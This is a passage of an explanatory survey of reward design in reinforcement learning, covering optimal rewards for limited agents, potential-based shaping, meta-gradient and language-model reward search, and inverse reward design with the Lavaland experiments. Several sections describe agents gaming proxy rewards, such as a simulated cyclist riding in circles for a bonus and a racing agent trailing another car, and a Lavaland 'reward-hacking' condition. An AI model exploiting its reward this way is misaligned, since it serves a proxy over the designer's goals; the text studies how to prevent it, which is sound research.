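$$Q^{H}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{b} Q^{H-1}(s',b)\Big], \qquad Q^{0} = 0$$

Here T̂ is the estimated probability of reaching state s′. Going from the end of one outer corridor to the end of the other takes six moves. The agent then has to eat, and the reward comes one step later, so it may need to plan eight steps ahead to take a worm into account. If it plans less far ahead, every plan looks equally worthless under the designer's objective from some places, so the agent moves at random there.

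To help with this, the experimenters offered the search a second ingredient for the reward, called *inverse recency*:

$$\varphi_c(s,a,h) = 1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a,h)}$$

The number c counts the steps since the agent last took action a in state s. The feature equals 0 if that was one step ago, 0.5 after two steps and 0.99 after a hundred. A positive weight on it therefore encourages the agent to take actions it has not taken recently in that state, so it searches the corridors fairly systematically until a worm comes within planning range. Unlike the usual exploration bonuses, this one never fades, which helps because the worms keep moving.

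Sorg and colleagues found the best weights separately for each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the agent doesn't plan, so no reward can help it. From depth 8 onwards the designer's objective already leads to optimal behaviour, so a designed reward brings no gain, as the four-agent comparison predicts. At the depths in between, the gain was large. At some depths, an agent with the designed reward did at least as well as one that planned two steps further with the designer's objective.

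In another version of the experiment, the agent cannot see a worm unless it is standing on it. It plans without any depth limit, but with a model built on the assumption that the present observation contains everything relevant, so it has no record of which corridors it has already checked. Singh and colleagues counted the worms eaten in lives of 10,000 steps, while Sorg measured the rate over 200,000 steps, which is converted here to worms per 10,000 steps.

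| Agent | Worms in a 10,000-step life | Worms per 10,000 steps in a long life |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's objective as reward | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| Random behaviour | 60.5 | 60 |
| Best reward found | 408.7 | 745 |
| Agent that remembers which corridors it has checked | not measured | 1,153 |

The agent with the designer's objective eats fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps. Its model predicts that worms may turn up again where it found one before, so it keeps trying the same place. But a new worm never appears where the agent ate the last one. Nothing in the agent's planning makes it look elsewhere, so it stays stuck, while an agent that moves at random keeps moving.

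The best reward has a weight of 0.989 on inverse recency and only 0.147 on eating. The inverse-recency weight has to be large enough to outweigh the model's false predictions of food nearby. In long lives, an agent with this reward eats about 65% as many worms as the one that remembers what it has checked, although the reward does not improve its model's predictions of where the worms are.

The comparison with the designer's objective makes the designed reward look better than it should, because the agent given that objective always takes the action its plan rates highest and gets stuck where an occasional random move would free it. Random behaviour is a better baseline, and the best reward does almost seven times as well as that in the shorter lives. The experimenters had to work out what the agent lacked and think of inverse recency themselves, and the search only found how much weight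 to give it.

Another of their worlds has a dark room in the middle, where the agent's location sensor cannot tell two squares apart. When the designer's objective is its reward, the agent keeps entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. The best reward penalises places where the model's predictions have recently been wrong, so the agent takes the longer route around the room. This raises its score from 0.0138 to 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best policy that avoids the room.

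Sorg and colleagues then tested the same reward in another world, where a fan blows the agent back from the direct route in a way its model cannot represent. The agent got 0.0782 worms per step with this reward, compared with 0.0806 with the reward tuned in that world and 0.0335 with the designer's objective. So the reward was suited to a weakness the agent had in both worlds, not just to the layout of the first.

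### Rewards that leave the best policy alone

Designers used reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help agents learn, long before this work. The extra rewards can lead an agent to behave in ways the designer did not intend. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an experiment in which a simulated cyclist earned a bonus for riding towards a goal but paid no penalty for riding away. The agent rode in circles, collecting the bonus on every lap.

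Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that rules this out. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward to each move from s to s′:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential but has to pay when it moves back. Over a whole life the extra rewards cancel, except for the first term:

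$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The value of every policy from a given starting state changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward guarantees this unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Potential-based shaping can be very useful to a bounded agent. If the potential of each garden square is its value under the optimal policy, then A has 7.2, B has 8 and D has 7.29. Under the shaped reward, moving from A to B earns 0.9 × 8 − 7.2 = 0, while moving to D earns 0.9 × 7.29 − 7.2 = −0.639. A robot that looks only one step ahead now crosses the bed. Sorg proves that suitable potentials can fully compensate for limited planning depth when planning is otherwise exact. But the designer would need to have solved the problem already to know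 the optimal values, so in practice she estimates them, for example from the distance to a goal.

Shaping's guarantee to preserve the optimal policy becomes a handicap when the agent cannot reach that policy, because it excludes rewards that would improve the agent's behaviour. In the foraging world with hidden worms, the agent gets stuck by following the policy that is best according to its model. Shaping keeps that policy the best, so the agent stays stuck. Inverse recency helps because it changes which policy is best according to the model.

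For agents that learn by Q-learning, shaping has only a temporary effect. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2011) proved that adding F has the same effect on learning as adding Φ(s) to the agent's initial estimates. Given the same experiences, both learners make the same updates, and under the usual exploration rules they choose actions with the same probabilities. Shaping therefore changes only where the agent starts, and its effect fades as the agent learns. Singh and colleagues point to the version of their Boxes world in which food appears only halfway through the agent's life. A shaping reward for opening boxes would be useful there only if its effect lasted until the food appeared.

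Shaping also has a problem when a planner samples a few possible futures instead of calculating over all of them. The planner's errors arise all along a plan, but the total shaping reward depends only on where the plan starts and ends. Sorg tested such a planner in Othello, comparing shaping rewards with less restricted ones. The less restricted rewards did better when the planner looked 16 moves ahead. They had no advantage at 2 moves, and at 32 the best results of the two approaches were statistically indistinguishable.

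*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, observes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics rely on direct shaping rewards that lack the guarantee. In its tests, potential-based shaping sped up learning only slightly, though it was less sensitive to the scale of the reward.

### When a more capable agent inherits the reward

A reward that makes up for an agent's weaknesses may mislead a successor that doesn't have them. The four-agent comparison shows that an unbounded agent cannot gain from a designed reward, but it doesn't show that such an agent can safely use one made for a weaker agent.

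In the wet garden, half of the robot's attempts to leave the flower bed fail. Suppose the designer can adjust only the flower penalty. With the full penalty, the robot that plans three steps ahead wanders about and scores 3.0 on her objective. Without it, the robot crosses the bed and scores 5.73, so she removes the penalty. She then installs a planner with no depth limit and keeps the modified reward. Under that reward, crossing is worth 7.36 and taking the path 6.56, so the new robot also crosses and still scores 5.73 on her objective. With her objective as its reward, it would have taken the path and scored 6.56.

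Singh and colleagues quote a similar conclusion about evolution from the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. An agent that fully understood how the world works would do strictly better by maximising its expected number of descendants than by also valuing intermediate things such as eating. Sorg uses the same economists' example of people who stay afraid of a snake after hearing that it is harmless. The fear makes up for being bad at telling snakes apart, but someone who could identify every snake would be better off without it.

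Fish-or-Bait partly tests whether a tuned reward still works when the agent becomes less limited. Sorg took the reward tuned for 25,000 steps and let the agent live longer. It kept eating worms, and by step 26,000 an agent with a reward tuned for the longer lifetime had overtaken it. Both agents used the same learning algorithm, so the result shows the effect of more time but not of better planning or modelling. The planning-depth experiment doesn't test a fixed reward with a better planner, because Sorg and colleagues optimised the reward again at each depth. They also moved rewards between environments, but always for the same kind of agent.

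How much an inherited reward would hurt a successor's performance probably depends on the form of the reward. In the dark room, the reward penalizes the agent's own prediction errors, so the penalty should shrink towards zero for a successor that can tell the two squares apart. The weight on inverse recency would not shrink in this way, so an agent that knew exactly where to look for worms would still get up to 0.989 for a long-neglected action, compared with 0.147 for eating. In Acrobot, the best reward was about the same at every resolution, so not every designed reward needs adjusting whenever the agent changes.

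The results imply that a designer who upgrades an agent should test its reward again, and should keep a record of her own objective to test it against. If the old reward fails, she has to search for a new one. Sorg's comparisons don't count the computation used to search for rewards, and Sorg names as an open question whether that computation would do more good if the designer used it on the agent itself.

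## Finding good reward functions: search, gradients and language models

Before the firm can compare two rewards for its watering robot, it has to simulate robots that learn under each of them, in many gardens, for a whole summer at a time. The total cost is a product:

$$\text{steps} = \text{candidate rewards} \times \text{learner settings} \times \text{lifetimes per setting} \times \text{steps per lifetime}$$

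For Hungry-Thirsty, the first and last factors alone give the 243 million steps mentioned earlier. Ten combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, with 100 lifetimes each, would bring the total to 243 billion. The number of lifetimes is hard to reduce because some worlds are much easier than others, and halving the random error in an average takes four times as many runs. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, reduced this noise by comparing reward functions on the same sample of worlds, so that no candidate benefited from a luckier placement of food and water.

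### Enumerating and breeding rewards

Singh and colleagues tried every candidate reward on a grid because they wanted to see what good rewards look like, not to find them efficiently. Trying every candidate becomes impractical with more parameters because the number of candidates grows exponentially. With nine permitted values per parameter, a reward with four parameters has 6,561 versions and one with ten has about 3.5 billion.

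In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) replaced the grid with genetic programming, a form of simulated evolution in which each candidate is a small computer program. Here, each program computes a reward from the agent's state. The search scores each program by simulating agents that use it, keeps the best ones, and alters or recombines them to make the next generation. The designer does not have to fix the form of the reward in advance.

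*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) gives early results from Hungry-Thirsty. Programs that received only hunger and thirst, the same inputs as in the exhaustive search, produced a better reward than the best one from the exhaustive search because they were not confined to that search's grid. When Niekum added the agent's coordinates, the search lagged for about ten generations and then found a slightly better reward still. Food and water are always in corners, so location may be somewhat informative in every world.

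Niekum also added two or four useless inputs, which were random integers. Progress slowed relatively little, so the search apparently learned to ignore them. This partly answers the objection that the experimenters in 2009 had picked the relevant inputs themselves.

Evolutionary search still gets only one score from each simulated lifetime. Sorg objects that such methods also ignore what the designer knows about how the agent turns reward into behaviour.

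### Following the gradient through a planner

In 2010, Sorg, Singh and Lewis used that knowledge in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, in an algorithm called policy gradient for reward design. It adjusts the reward during the agent's single lifetime and applies to agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead. The reward is a weighted sum of features, R = η·φ, and the algorithm learns the weights η. A planner converts these weights into scores for actions, the scores determine behaviour, and behaviour determines how well the agent does by the designer's objective. If each of these steps is differentiable, the designer can calculate which small change in η would improve the agent's performance on that objective.

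To make the link from scores to behaviour smooth, the agent chooses at random, with a preference for high scores:

$$\mu(a) = \frac{e^{\tau Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\tau Q(b)}}$$

A larger τ makes it choose the top-scoring action more consistently. The relative change in the probability of an action, as the reward weights change, is

$$\frac{\nabla_\eta\, \mu(a)}{\mu(a)} = \tau\Big[\nabla_\eta Q(a) - \sum_b \mu(b)\,\nabla_\eta Q(b)\Big]$$

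So raising a weight makes an action more likely if it raises that action's score by more than the average. The remaining piece is the gradient of the score itself, which follows the same recursion as planning:

$$\nabla_\eta Q^{H}(o,a) = \varphi(o,a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} \hat{T}(o' \mid o,a)\, \nabla_\eta Q^{H-1}(o', b^{*})$$

Here o is what the agent observes, b\* is the best next action according to the plan, and the recursion ends with a gradient of zero at depth 0. The resulting gradient is an expected discounted count of the features the agent would encounter by following the plan, much like the visitation frequencies. The agent can therefore compute it while planning, and the computation grows only linearly with the number of weights.

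After each action the algorithm makes two updates, where r is the reward by the designer's measure:

$$z \leftarrow \beta z + \frac{\nabla_\eta\, \mu(a)}{\mu(a)}, \qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta + \alpha\,(r z - \lambda \eta)$$

The trace z is a fading record of which weights made the agent's recent choices more likely. If r is high, those weights rise. The λ term keeps them from growing without limit.

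The garden robot that plans three steps ahead shows why the trace matters. Its plan through the flower bed contains 0.9 discounted visits to the bed, and its other plans contain none, so a milder flower penalty makes crossing more likely. If the robot crosses, the designer's measure first gives −1 for the flowers, which strengthens the penalty, and then 1 for every step on the vegetables, which weakens it. If the robot stays on the vegetables, the later rewards credited to its first step weaken the penalty more than the initial −1 strengthened it only if β is above 0.5.

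Sorg and colleagues prove that the weights converge to stable points of this process, which are typically local optima. The proof assumes a fixed model, shrinking step sizes, a positive λ and long-run behaviour that doesn't depend on where the agent starts. Their experiments used a constant step size and λ = 0, and in some of them the agent was still learning its model. The algorithm worked in these experiments, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

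They tested it in a version of the foraging world with three corridors, in which planning seven steps ahead is enough. They started each agent with the designer's objective as its reward and compared it with an identical planner whose reward stayed fixed. In one test the reward was a table with 324 entries, one for each combination of observation and action. Even with only two permitted values per entry, a grid would have about 10⁹⁷ points. Within 5,000 steps, agents at every planning depth came close to the best possible performance. With a smaller set of features based on how recently the agent had visited each place, agents that planned four to six steps ahead reached that level faster, but agents that planned fewer steps ahead never reached it.

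The table does so well because it can produce any policy at all, however bad the agent's model. To make the planner's scores equal any desired function C, the designer sets

$$R(o,a) = C(o,a) - \gamma \sum_{o'} \hat{T}(o' \mid o,a)\, \max_{b} C(o',b)$$

Sorg and colleagues confirmed this by giving agents a model without the walls between the corridors. The agents still reached the best performance eventually, but learning took more than ten times as long, and the agent that ignored the model learned fastest. A reward table like this is a policy in another form, and it would probably be of little use to an agent with a different model. The recency features can express less, but they describe something that other agents might also need.

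The method still needed some outer search. For every planning depth, Sorg and colleagues tried many values of α and β and reported the best, so a designer would have to simulate more than one lifetime to match their results.

### Following the gradient through a learner

A planner applies a new reward at once, but in a learner such as a Q-learning agent, the reward acts through thousands of small updates. Each update affects what the agent does and so what it experiences next. The designer has to trace a reward value's influence through all of these updates to find out how it affected the agent over its lifetime.

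Dabney and Barto computed the gradient by running a lifetime, then applying the chain rule to every update of the agent's estimates, from the last step back to the first. In Hungry-Thirsty, they changed the reward after each lifetime. After more than 100 lifetimes, the reward was almost as good as the best one found by exhaustive search, and the run took minutes rather than hours. If the agent never ate during a lifetime, there was no gradient, so they changed the reward at random and tried again.

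They also tested using the optimal values as rewards in a simple maze with a goal, but this did no better than random negative rewards. The agent found a loop of states with positive values and stayed there instead of going to the goal. Using the differences between successive values as a shaping reward worked well in the same maze.

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, applied the idea to neural networks. One network, with weights θ, chooses actions. Another, with weights η, supplies an extra reward, which the agent adds to the designer's. After each batch of experience the first network takes a step towards more of the combined reward, which changes its weights to θ′. The second network is then adjusted to increase J, the return by the designer's measure alone:

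$$\nabla_\eta J = \nabla_{\theta'} J \;\cdot\; \nabla_\eta \theta'$$

The right-hand factor is the effect of the extra reward on the agent's latest update, and the left-hand factor is the effect of that update on the designer's return. If a higher reward for some action would have made the agent choose it more often, and choosing it more often would have raised the designer's return, the reward for that action goes up. Researchers call the product a *meta-gradient* because it is the gradient of one learning process with respect to the settings of another.

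Agents with the learned reward beat the same agents without it on all 15 Atari video games, by more than ten percent on nine of them. But the comparison favours the learned reward, because Zheng and colleagues tried several settings of the new component and plotted the best results, while the ordinary agents kept their default settings. They also tested the learned reward on simulated bodies that learned to move and received the designer's reward only every 20 steps, this time without tuning the component separately for each task. The learned reward improved results on four of the five tasks and worsened them on the fifth, which used a four-legged "ant".

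This method evaluates a reward only by its effect on the next update, and it keeps changing the reward during a single task. Singh and colleagues instead defined the problem as finding a fixed reward function that serves new agents over whole lifetimes in many environments. Zheng and colleagues returned to that problem in 2019. In each simulated lifetime, a new agent with random weights faced a newly drawn task, and the reward network learned to increase the agent's total return over the lifetime. They could not feasibly trace every update through a lifetime, so they stopped the calculation after a fixed number of updates and used another network to estimate the return from the rest of the lifetime.

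Rewards judged over a lifetime performed better than rewards judged by single episodes in three of the environments. Trying an object of unknown value can ruin one episode but improve all the later ones. In one of the three environments, two objects swapped values every 250 episodes. The reward judged over a lifetime began to penalise the currently better object a few episodes before each swap, which made the agent's choices more random and helped it adapt afterwards.

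The learned reward still worked when the experimenters reversed the meaning of the movement actions, but agents that had inherited a trained policy did poorly. These tests changed the agent and its controls but did not involve a new kind of environment.

Calculating these meta-gradients requires an agent whose policy is differentiable. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) avoids this requirement by calculating the gradient for a simplified model of the agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead. The resulting update can work for any kind of learner, but its quality depends on how closely the model resembles the actual learner.

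### Trial and error by people

Most designers write a reward, watch what the agent does and change the reward, without using any of these methods. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by this kind of trial and error.

Combining several signals into one reward can work very well. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, writes that OpenAI's team did this for the video game Dota, and that training was about ten times slower when they based the reward only on winning and losing. At Sony, engineers building a racing agent first rewarded progress along the track, but the agent sometimes followed a faster car to collect that reward without risking a crash, so they added a reward for overtaking.

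But a designer who keeps adjusting a reward until one learner does well may end up with a reward that suits only that learner. Booth and colleagues measured the extent of this problem in Hungry-Thirsty, with lives cut into episodes of 200 steps. They trained ten Q-learning agents with each of 5,196 reward functions, then repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates. They also compared Q-learning with three neural-network algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN) on 107 reward functions written by experts. Each time, they ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger and calculated the correlation between rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

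| What changed | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, six pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

A correlation of 0.07 means the two settings rank a pair of rewards in the same order only about 54% of the time. Part of this disagreement is probably noise, since ten runs are too few to separate rewards with similar scores. The large differences were real, though. One reward gave about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 12,600 at 0.99, averaged over 1,000 fresh runs.

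Another reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues had chosen it because the difference was so extreme, and on retesting the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. DDQN still scored about nine times higher, but the smaller gap shows how much selection can exaggerate such results.

They then gave 30 experts an hour each to train the best agent they could. The experts chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and could win a bonus for a top-ten result. All but one added rewards for things other than eating, although every available algorithm could learn from the designer's objective alone.

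Of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that at least worked in easy layouts, 15 had overfitted by the researchers' criterion, meaning that a reward they had rejected did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. However, the researchers did not check whether the final choices were better with the experts' own algorithms, so some of the 15 may have chosen badly rather than overfitted.

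Whether the experts' rewards worked also depended on the layout. Booth and colleagues calculated the optimal policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it was as good as the best policy for the real task. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. One expert gave 0.5 for every step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty. When the food was far away, the best policy under this reward was to stay by the water and go hungry.

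Most of the experts set the rewards by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. So even people trained in the subject confused reward with value. Failing the test doesn't necessarily make a reward bad by Singh and colleagues' definition, since a limited agent may do best with a reward whose optimal policy is wrong. But the experts meant their rewards to describe the task, and even a flawed description is evidence of what they wanted.

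Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. The first definition stays fixed and is used to compare agents, while the designer can tune the second as freely as the learning rate. They also suggest that automated methods search for the reward and the other settings together. Many such methods fix the reward before optimising the rest of the agent, and that reward may no longer be the best once the agent has changed.

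### Trial and error by language models

Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to design reward functions. An early and influential example is Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced that year. Eureka gives a language model the source code of a simulated environment and a short description of the task, and the model writes several reward functions as code. Eureka then trains an agent with each one and measures the agent's success at the task. It returns the results to the model, along with a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and the model revises the best candidate.

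Searching for reward functions with a language model is close to genetic programming, with the model replacing random mutation. A model given the environment's code can distinguish a thirst variable from a random integer before any agent is trained, so the search needs fewer candidates. People can also read the reward function it writes, unlike the weights of a neural network. Each candidate still needs its own training runs, so the compute per candidate stays the same.

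Overfitting also remains a risk. If all the feedback comes from one algorithm in one simulator, it doesn't show whether the model's revision improved the reward in general or only suited that algorithm. A designer can check by keeping some environments and at least one other learner out of the search, then scoring the finished reward on them. Metoyer ran a test of this kind by adding a reset action to a key-and-door puzzle, and the selected reward failed it.

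## When the designer makes mistakes: treating the written reward as evidence

Many of the rewards that experts wrote for Booth and colleagues worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite corners. An agent that takes its reward literally cannot notice such a failure. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suggest that the agent instead treat the written reward as evidence about the designer's objective, taking into account the environment she wrote it for.

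Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build on Singh and colleagues' definition but assume that the designer, rather than the agent, is limited. Singh's designer knows her objective and writes a reward that differs from it only to make up for the agent's limits, so the agent does best by pursuing that reward as written. If the agent in Hungry-Thirsty worked out that only food counts and ignored its penalty for thirst, it would probably eat less. Hadfield-Menell's designer writes a reward that differs from her objective because she overlooked something, so an agent that follows it exactly may do harm.

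### One training environment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the designer's task, the *reward design problem*, as a list of four things:

$$P = \langle\, r^{*},\ \tilde{M},\ \tilde{\mathcal{R}},\ \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{r}, \tilde{M}) \,\rangle$$

Here r\* is the designer's objective, or the true reward. M̃ is the training environment, where she expects the agent to work, and R̃ is the set of proxy rewards she could write. The last item is her model of the agent, which gives the probability of each trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) if the agent has the proxy r̃. She looks for the proxy that leads to the highest total of r\*.

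This version has a single training environment instead of Singh's distribution of target environments. Its objective is also narrower, since it must be a sum of rewards over states rather than any function of a history. With only one environment to test in, the designer can write a proxy that works there and fails elsewhere. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a company that builds a warehouse of mock homes and has roboticists adjust the reward until its robot behaves well in them. The robot then goes into real homes that the warehouse may not have covered.

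*Inverse reward design* is the same problem from the agent's side. The agent knows the training environment, the possible proxies, the designer's model of the agent and the proxy she chose, and must infer r\*. In principle, the designer could model the agent as limited, in which case a penalty for thirst would be evidence that she cares about food. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume in their calculations that the designer expects nearly optimal planning, which leaves out the cases that interested Singh.

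Other researchers still start from a goal and look for a reward, as Singh did. *RDA* (2026) also extends the 2009 definition, but it adds an instruction, such as a text or a video, and searches for the reward whose trained agent best satisfies it.

### Working back from the proxy

The inference represents each trajectory as a list of features φ, such as the time spent on flowers and on vegetables. A reward function gives each feature a weight, and the total reward is the dot product of weights and features, much as a policy's value is the dot product of rewards and visitation frequencies. Let θ\* be the weights in the designer's objective and θ̃ those in her proxy.

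The agent begins by working out what the proxy would make it do in the training environment. The average features of that behaviour are φ̃, so θ\*·φ̃ is how well the proxy works by the designer's own measure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then assume that the designer is more likely to write a proxy the better it works:

$$P(\tilde\theta \mid \theta^{*}, \tilde M) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \theta^{*}\cdot\,\tilde\varphi}}{Z(\theta^{*})}$$

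The *rationality parameter* β is how good the agent assumes the designer is at choosing proxies. If β is 0, she picks them at random. If β is very large, she almost always picks one that leads to the best behaviour available. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities of all possible proxies add up to one.

Bayes' rule reverses the direction. The agent starts with a prior probability P(θ) for each candidate objective and multiplies it by the probability that a designer with that objective would have written this proxy. The result is the posterior, the agent's belief after seeing the proxy:

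$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{\beta\, \theta\cdot\tilde\varphi}}{Z(\theta)}\; P(\theta)$$

Suppose the garden's owner writes a flower penalty of 1 after considering only 1 and 3. Her true penalty is also either 1 or 3, and the robot initially considers both equally likely. If the robot plans perfectly, it crosses the bed when the written penalty is 1 and takes the path when it is 3.

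| True penalty | Value of crossing | Value of the path | Chance she writes 1, if β = 1 | Chance she writes 1, if β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 6.561 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 6.561 | 0.24 | 0.003 |

With β = 1, the robot assigns a probability of 0.65/(0.65 + 0.24), or about 73%, to the true penalty being 1. With β = 5, that probability rises to more than 99%.

Suppose the owner might also have strong feelings about ponds, but the training garden has no pond. The weight her objective gives to ponds then makes no difference to how well any proxy works in that garden. It therefore has no effect on the likelihood, and the robot's belief about it stays the same as the prior. Even if the proxy gives ponds zero weight, the robot doesn't take this as a sign that ponds don't matter.

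Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the principle more broadly, saying that two reward functions that lead to similar behaviour in training should be equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote. Under their formula, this holds exactly for features that are missing from the training environment, but only approximately for the others. For example, true penalties of 0.5 and 1.5 both make crossing the best route. With β = 1, however, the owner writes a penalty of 1 with probability 0.75 if the true penalty is 0.5 and 0.55 if it is 1.5, because a mistake would lose her less reward at 1.5. As β grows, both probabilities approach 1, so the difference disappears.

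The hard part of the calculation is Z:

$$Z(\theta) = \int e^{\beta\, \theta\cdot\varphi(\theta')}\, d\theta'$$

The integral runs over every proxy θ′ that the designer could have written, and φ(θ′) is the average behaviour that each would produce. The robot has to solve a separate planning problem to find the behaviour for each proxy, so even a coarse grid over ten weights would require solving billions. Z must be included because it differs between candidate objectives. Without it, the robot would favour any objective under which everything scores highly, such as one that rewards trampling flowers.

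Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of proxies. The other integrates over possible trajectories instead of proxies, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. The agent plans with the proxy in the training environment, treats the result as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and infers what objective would explain those demonstrations. A larger β represents more trust in the designer.

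All this assumes that the designer fitted the proxy to a known environment. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead assumes that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward. Under that assumption, the robot could not conclude that the proxy lacks a pond penalty because the designer's environment had no pond.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world in which a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The designer's training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, a terrain she did not think of. The experimenters compared robots that took the proxy literally with robots that inferred a posterior and planned cautiously, and recorded the share of runs in which each robot entered lava.

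In the *side-effect* condition, the robot has a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. Training contained no lava, so the robot would have behaved the same way there whatever the weight on that feature. The cautious robot therefore does not rely on the proxy's weight for lava.

In the *reward-hacking* condition, two sensors agree about every square in training. In the test, one sensor misreads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. If the proxy relies on the first sensor, a robot that takes the proxy at face value goes into the lava. Under the inference, the designer could just as well have intended a reward based on the other sensor, so the cautious robot heads for a square that both sensors identify as the target.

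These conditions are artificially easy because the robot's features identify the danger. In a harder version, the robot receives 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain, and none of them stands for lava. The designer wants to give 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one variant, she fits a linear formula to 1,000 examples of these terrains. In the other, she trains a classifier to sort squares into the three types and assigns rewards based on its output.

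In the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions, the cautious robot entered lava in a smaller share of runs than the literal one, and the results with the linear formula were similar. With the classifier, all the methods did much worse. The classifier has no category for lava, so it is fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target. The inference then uses these labels instead of the original 50 numbers.

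The results show that the method can keep a robot out of lava, but a robot that never moved would also have had a perfect score. The experiment also involved no human reward designers. In the two easier conditions, the experimenters chose the proxy at random, so the robots that took it literally were following arbitrary weights rather than a designer's honest mistakes.

### Planning for the worst sampled reward

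Having a posterior doesn't by itself make the robot careful. If it maximises expected reward, it behaves as though the average reward function were certainly right. Suppose a new garden has a pond where the flower bed was, and the robot thinks that a step in the pond could be worth −10, 0 or 10, all equally likely. Consider only the two familiar routes:

| Reward for a step in the pond | Value of the route through the pond | Value of the path |
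|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.9 | 6.561 |
| 0 | 8.1 | 6.561 |
| 10 | 17.1 | 6.561 |

The pond route is worth 8.1 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' planner instead samples reward functions from the posterior and chooses the trajectory whose lowest total reward across the sample is highest. Under this maximin rule, the robot takes the path.

They compared two versions of the planner. One finds the worst reward function for the trajectory as a whole. The other does this separately at every time step, so it can penalise the robot for the pond under one reward function and for a patch of gravel under another. The second version is more pessimistic, and it was substantially more robust in their tests. They suspect this is because their sample of reward functions was small and approximate. The step-by-step planner only needs the sample to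 contain, for each dangerous terrain, some reward function that penalises it, whereas the whole-trajectory planner needs a single reward function that penalises all of them.

A maximin planner also needs a *reference point*, because adding a different constant to each sampled reward can change which option has the best worst case. Suppose the designer measures every value in the table above relative to the pond route. The pond route then scores 0 in every row, and the path scores 7.46, −1.54 and −10.54. The path now has the lower worst case, so the robot walks into the pond, although the ranking within each row hasn't changed. Hadfield-Menell pointed out on AXRP that the inference cannot identify these constants, so they are more or less arbitrary.

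Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- *The starting state.* Its reward is set to zero under every sampled reward function, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.
- *The behaviour in training.* The average features from the training environment count as zero, so an uncertain robot tries to behave as it would have there.
- *The other trajectories available.* The planner subtracts a smoothed version of the highest total possible under each reward function, which makes the score roughly a measure of regret.

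The second worked best in a preliminary comparison, which they ran to choose a planner for the main experiment. They think it did best because the test maps were so similar to the training map that the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

They also admit that such a robot avoids unexpected good things, "like a giant pot of gold", as well as bad ones. In the garden, it takes the path even if the owner would love to see it in the pond. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) describes an extreme form of this, "blindness to success", in which the agent ignores its goal and stays in states it considers safe. Liampas compared planning for the worst of 10 or 100 sampled rewards with subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average reward. Subtracting the variance once gave the best compromise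 between reward and certainty, but even this planner took very safe routes that earned much less while the agent was still unsure of the objective.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies caution during learning instead of planning. The aim is to weaken the agent's updates wherever the proxy reward is likely to be far from the true reward.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a different worry about predictability, which seems valuable in a powerful system. A text editor that does exactly what the user types is easier to predict than a search engine that guesses what the user meant. Hadfield-Menell replied that in complex settings, predictable systems are often "predictably bad".

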